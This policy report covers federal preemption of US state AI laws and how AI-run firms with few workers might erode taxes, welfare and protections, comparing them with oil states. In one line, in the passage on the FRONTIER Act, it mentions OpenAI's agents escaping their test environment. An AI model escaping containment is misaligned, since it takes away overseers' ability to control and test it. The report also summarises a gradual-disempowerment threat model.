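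In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump's executive order of December 2025 then created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" rules. Congress can override state law, as it did when it deregulated airlines and set limits on car exhaust, but a president's order cannot do that by itself, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains. The task force therefore has to win in court, one law at a time. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already displace laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

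A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would instead bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI, but let them regulate how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. These audits would be more frequent than the annual ones Illinois requires. But the federal duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, and until then states could not respond to dangers that Congress had overlooked. Utah's Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the state's failed bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

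On July 23, the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, moved its safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), published just after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office said the June draft would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

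Supporters of a single national rule reasonably complain that states are passing many AI laws, some of which conflict. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Schruers cites states that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, opposes any attempt to "tie the hands of states" that want to protect workers.

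In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, which meets in January. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would change the FRONTIER Act's preemption so that the act sets a minimum standard and stricter state laws stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte has not signed on to her changes and that she may proceed without him. She has not released the full text. Someone would have to decide which law is stricter if, for example, a state required more audits than the federal law but set looser requirements for auditors.

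As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general law overriding state rules on AI. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, fewer than the 60 they would normally need to bring a bill to a vote, and their majorities in the House and Senate are too small to override a veto. Trump wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, so he may reject a federal minimum that lets California, New York and Illinois set stricter rules.

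## What changes when the capital a government hosts needs few workers

Data centers bring a state a great deal of capital but few permanent jobs. AI-run enterprises could bring the same mix of much capital and little staff to industries that now employ millions. Whether that would wear down protections depends on the condition from the two-state example, in which a government drops a protection when

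r × m > w × V

Here m is the capital a government attracts if it alone drops the protection, r is the revenue from each unit of capital, V is what the protection is worth to residents, and w is the weight the government gives to their loss.

### How easily the firms could leave

When a company with employees moves, it has to dismiss them or persuade them to come along. A bookkeeping company run by AI agents could register in another country, rent servers there and keep the same clients. This would fit Inference Magazine's prediction that AI makes firms more mobile, but the company would still depend on chips, power, courts and customers.

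A company can move its computing only to places with spare chips and the electricity to run them. Suppose AI-run firms in State A use 1,000 megawatts of data center capacity, and data centers elsewhere have 50 megawatts to spare. At most 5 percent of the computing can leave this year, however A changes its rules. When a firm leaves, the owner of its old servers can rent them to someone else. State A then loses tax on the departed firm's profit but keeps its taxes on the building and the electricity. Over five or ten years, companies can build data centers elsewhere, and A could lose those taxes as well.

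Courts tie a company to a country less than data centers do, because the company can register under a trusted legal system and operate elsewhere. Customers tie it most strongly. If France taxes bookkeeping services or sets safety rules for them, the company must comply to serve French clients, wherever its servers are.

The size of m therefore depends on the rule. It could be large for rules that come with a charter, such as limits on owners' liability. It is small in any one year for rules on data centers, but grows over time. It is close to zero for rules on sales, unless the company is willing to give up the customers.

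### What a firm without workers is worth to its host

A firm with no staff usually brings its host less tax revenue than an ordinary firm of the same size. Suppose a country taxes wages at 40 percent and profit at 20 percent. A company that produces $100 million of value a year and pays $60 million of it in wages yields $24 million in tax on wages and $8 million in tax on profit, a total of $32 million. If AI agents replace the whole staff and the $60 million becomes profit, the country collects $20 million and gets no jobs. In this respect, governments have less reason to compete for AI-run enterprises than for car plants.

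But the same change reduces the revenue that governments get from existing employers. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, point out that most OECD countries tax labor much more heavily than capital, so tax revenue may not keep up with growth. A government short of money values each extra dollar more. In the two-state example with slow-moving capital, a state could gain only 10 in revenue by giving up protection worth 20. It would drop the protection if a unit of revenue became more than twice as valuable.

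*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how automation would affect government budgets in the European Union. In its main scenario, machines take over a further 5 percent of tasks in private industry and 2.5 percent in public services such as health care and education. The economy grows by 12 percent, but government deficits still rise by nearly 1 percent of GDP if public services expand to meet growing demand.

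In a simplified example, a country produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages, and collects 32 in tax at the rates from the company example. Automation then raises output to 112 and cuts the wage share from 60 to 55 percent. Tax revenue rises to 34.7, but spending that kept pace with the economy would rise to 35.8. The gap is 1 percent of output.

In the model, all displaced workers find other jobs and wages rise, so the estimate does not cover mass unemployment. Deficits generally grow most in countries that tax labor much more heavily than capital. The increase in Greece and Slovakia is more than three times that in the Netherlands or Luxembourg. An increase of this size would strain budgets without wiping out revenue from taxes on wages. *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, likewise warns against assuming that AI will quickly eliminate that revenue.

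Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider a more extreme future in which machines can do nearly all valuable work. They calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing wages, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Capital's share of output is α, and the share that goes to wages is 1 − α. When the share of pay that people keep falls by 1 percent, they work about ε percent less. The table assumes that ε is 0.5.

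| Capital's share of output | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 83% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% |

The United States collects about 25 percent of GDP in tax. On these assumptions, no tax on wages could raise that much once capital's share passed about 71 percent. Wages might still rise in dollars if output grew fast enough, but taxes on them would fund a shrinking share of government spending.

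Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes and estimate that a 37.5 percent tax on purchases could replace all current American taxes. Their model leaves out competition between countries, where a consumption tax has another advantage. The government collects it when residents buy something, wherever the seller is, so hosting the seller adds little revenue and r falls toward zero.

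A consumption tax raises no new money from residents who live on government payments. Suppose a woman without a job receives $1,375 a month from the government. With a 37.5 percent tax, she buys goods worth $1,000 and returns $375 to the government. The tax raises new money only from people with other income, especially the owners of AI companies, and many of them may live in another country.

In a later stage of Korinek and Lockwood's account, AI systems put most of what they produce into further growth or their own projects, so taxes on human consumption miss it. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly, at about 4 percent of its value a year in their simplest case, or $40 million on $1 billion of capital. If a neighboring country charged 2 percent, the owner could save $20 million a year by moving, so r would again matter a great deal.

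Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a worldwide tax with higher rates for the most profitable companies, perhaps by extending the OECD's minimum tax. The tax would let countries tax AI profits without losing the companies. But the United States has already obtained an exemption from parts of the 15 percent minimum and would have more to lose from a tax aimed at AI.

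### Whether governments would still need their people

This report has so far assumed that a government's concern for its residents stays the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this concern would weaken if governments needed their people less. Governments have long depended on their people for work, taxes and military service, so they had to offer something in return. They built schools partly because the economy needed skilled workers, and they extended political rights partly because they needed soldiers and taxpayers to cooperate.

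AI could remove each of a government's reasons to bargain with its citizens. If AI systems do most of the work, the government can get most of its revenue from their profits. If they also do much of the work of the police and the army, it has less to fear from mass protests or officers who refuse orders. Elections might continue, but the government would risk less by ignoring the results. All of this could happen without an AI system seeking power, since each step can look like a sensible way to save money or keep up with a rival country.

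Kulveit and colleagues do not think sharing the profits would solve the problem. Taxpayers have some power over a government because it needs their money. If citizens instead live on government payments, the government gains power over them.

A shortage of revenue and a lower w, the weight a government gives to its residents' interests, could together lead it to drop a protection. Suppose the shortage makes the 10 units of capital worth 15 to the government, and residents' loss of influence lowers w from 1 to 0.7. The protection worth 20 to residents now counts for only 14, so the government drops it. Neither change would have been enough alone. If w fell close to zero, the government might drop the protection even without a rival, and no agreement between governments would prevent that harm.

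### The evidence from oil states

Oil brings governments a lot of money and employs few people, so oil states are the closest existing test of what happens when the capital a government hosts needs few workers. Political scientists call a government that lives on such income a rentier state. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, after accounting for income, religion and other differences. Dependence on oil at the 1995 level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was associated with a score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point democracy scale.

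Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. Farming employs many more people for the same value of exports, and most of the money goes to private owners instead of the government. This fits the idea that governments listen less to people whose work they don't need.

Ross found weaker support for the theory's claim about taxes. Countries that got more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and purchases were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent. His measure also counted taxes on company profits together with taxes on people, so a government that got most of its revenue from taxes on a few AI companies would look like one that taxes its citizens.

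Something other than oil may explain the link between oil and dictatorship. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil disappeared when he compared each country with itself over time. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this kind of comparison in 2011 with data going back to 1800 and concluded that oil did not hold back democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, replied that this might be true before the 1970s but not after about 1980. In between, governments in developing countries had taken control of oil income that foreign companies used to keep. The political scientist Ranjit Lall filled in missing data statistically and got results that support Andersen and Ross, but other researchers using similar data found that the effect after 1980 was not robust.

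Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, found that 33 of 36 countries had become more democratic ten years after their oil production peaked. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points for larger producers. This is better evidence than a comparison of Kuwait with Denmark, because it follows the same countries as their oil income falls. But a fall in oil income can also cause an economic crisis, which can weaken a government regardless of who pays its taxes.

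Oil's effect on democracy varies by country. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbors. Ross estimates that a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

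Norway is the best-known exception. Its fuel exports were 13.5 percent of GDP in 1995, yet it remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It had been a democracy for decades before it found oil in the North Sea. The government taxes oil profits at 78 percent and puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad. Under a rule set by parliament, it aims to spend only the fund's expected return each year.

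The countries that host most AI companies today have more in common with Norway than with Angola. Norway's experience suggests that a government that already answers to voters can keep doing so after it gains a new source of money. However, most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay substantial taxes, so Norway's experience doesn't show whether a democracy can stay responsive when it doesn't need its people's work.

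Oil states also show that people can keep generous benefits while having little political power. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies. Ross cites research suggesting that such spending helped the Saudi government reduce pressure for democracy. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI output, claims that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about both.

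AI would be worse for residents than oil in one respect, because AI firms can move. Norway can tax oil companies' profits at 78 percent because they cannot take the oil elsewhere. An oil state does not depend on residents' taxes or have to compete with other locations, but a government that hosts mobile AI firms would have to keep them from leaving. This would give it a particular reason to weaken the protections they dislike.

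### Which protections these firms would want to weaken

A company with no employees pays no overtime, so a government cannot attract it by abolishing overtime pay. For such labor rules, m is zero when firms are fully AI-run, so competing for these firms gives governments no direct reason to change the rules. Olney's study of job protection is consistent with this, since weaker rules did not attract investment in industries that employed few people relative to their output.

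| Protection | What a firm without workers gains if it weakens | How competition reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Victims bear more of the losses | Directly |
| Taxes | The firm keeps more profit | Directly |
| Disclosure | The firm reveals less about its owners and accidents | Directly |
| Safety and oversight | It can use new systems sooner and with less testing | Directly |
| Energy and land-use rules | It gets cheaper power and faster construction | Directly |
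| Welfare and public services | Nothing, apart from lower taxes | Through lost revenue |
| Rules on pay, hours and dismissal | Nothing | Through workers' weaker bargaining position |

Some rules that protect workers fall outside this pattern because companies would have a reason to fight them even if they employed nobody. An AI-run pharmacy would gain if the government stopped requiring a human pharmacist on duty. A company that sells hiring software would gain if the government weakened rules against bias, such as those Colorado's 2024 law set for developers.

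Governments could weaken labor law to help firms that still employ people compete with AI-run ones. Suppose an accounting firm charges $100 to prepare a tax return, and $8 of that covers overtime pay, notice periods and accident insurance. An AI-run rival charges $95. If the government dropped those protections, the accounting firm could charge $92 and win back its customers, and its employees might support the change to save their jobs. But if the rival charged $40, the firm would still be too expensive at $92, and dropping the protections would not save those jobs.

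The pressure on labor law would therefore be greatest while people and AI systems cost about the same. It would also grow as workers lost the ability to threaten a strike or find another job. Later, fewer people would have jobs that labor law could protect, so V would fall and a government could repeal the law with less opposition.

Welfare is more exposed than labor law because it can shrink without any company opposing it. If governments compete by cutting taxes on AI firms, they have less money for child benefits and health care, just as more people may need help. In the past, European governments could protect their budgets from tax competition by taxing employees more. They could not do this for long if wages became a small part of the economy.

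Benefits can also fall behind without a government voting to cut them, as American cash assistance did. Bastani and colleagues examined what happens when benefits rise only with prices or wages, while automation makes the whole economy grow faster. In every EU scenario, the savings would be larger than the rise in the deficit. Governments might balance the budget this way because nobody's payment would fall, although people who live on benefits would get a smaller share of a richer economy.

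### Votes, growth, markets and hardware

People who lose their jobs can still vote. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians hesitate to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. If AI left most adults without wages, they would form a majority with a shared interest in taxing AI companies, and w might rise.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that votes could count for less if officials relied on AI systems to draft and explain laws that few people understood. That is possible but speculative. The two-state example is a stronger reply, because both governments gave their residents' losses full weight and still dropped the protection when 30 units of capital could move. Even if voters elect a government that wants to tax AI companies, they cannot stop a neighboring country from taxing them less.

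A richer economy could also fund more welfare with a smaller share of its output. A government that collects 25 percent of an economy of 100 has 25 to spend. If AI made the economy five times as large, collecting only 10 percent would give the government 50. Bastani and colleagues estimate that, in their main scenario, EU governments could provide 7.3 percent more public services without raising tax rates or widening the deficit, though people would want 11.3 percent more. If services stayed the same, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 percent of output.

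This is a good argument when a country's residents own the machines, but a much weaker one when foreigners do. In Bastani and colleagues' model, budgets get worse when foreign investors supply all the new capital, even if public services do not grow. The investors spend their profits abroad, so the host cannot tax their spending. It also loses the tax on their capital income if countries tax that income where the owner lives. Competition would worsen the host's budget further by lowering what it can charge.

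Large markets have a stronger defense, because they can set conditions for every company that sells to their residents. The European Union could require AI-run sellers to carry insurance, which would protect European victims even if a company's home state let it operate with almost no money. Governments could also tax AI services where people use them. Korinek and Lockwood favor using existing sales taxes for this, as long as businesses that use AI to produce other things are exempt. Another way to tax AI use is to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process. ITIF opposes any tax on AI use because it would make useful technology more expensive, while *Position* urges governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to do so.

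A government can use access to its market to make companies accept its rules only while its people have money to spend. An AI company that gets 60 percent of its sales from European households will accept almost any European rule that leaves it a profit. If those households lose their wages and their share of its sales falls to 5 percent, the company may prefer to leave Europe rather than comply. Small countries are already in that position with many large technology companies, because they account for little of those companies' sales.

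The last defense is to tax what cannot move. A government can tax a finished data center heavily before its owner would rather build another elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood would treat the computers separately from the site. Companies can make more computers, so a heavy tax on them leads to fewer purchases or sends the next set to another country. The supply of land is fixed, and a good grid connection can take years to build. If a site with power is worth $30 million a year more to a company than its next best choice, the government can charge nearly that much without losing the data center.

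Such charges could support a country with plenty of electricity and sites that few other places can match. They would raise little revenue where many places are equally suitable, and none in a country that only buys AI services from abroad.

Governments could also buy shares in AI companies, an option Korinek and Lockwood discuss alongside taxes. A public fund would receive dividends wherever the companies put their servers, so the government would have less reason to weaken its rules to attract them. But the government would then have income that didn't depend on its citizens' work or on firms within its borders, much like an oil state. Giving the shares to citizens instead would avoid this, because the government would still have to tax citizens to pay for its services.
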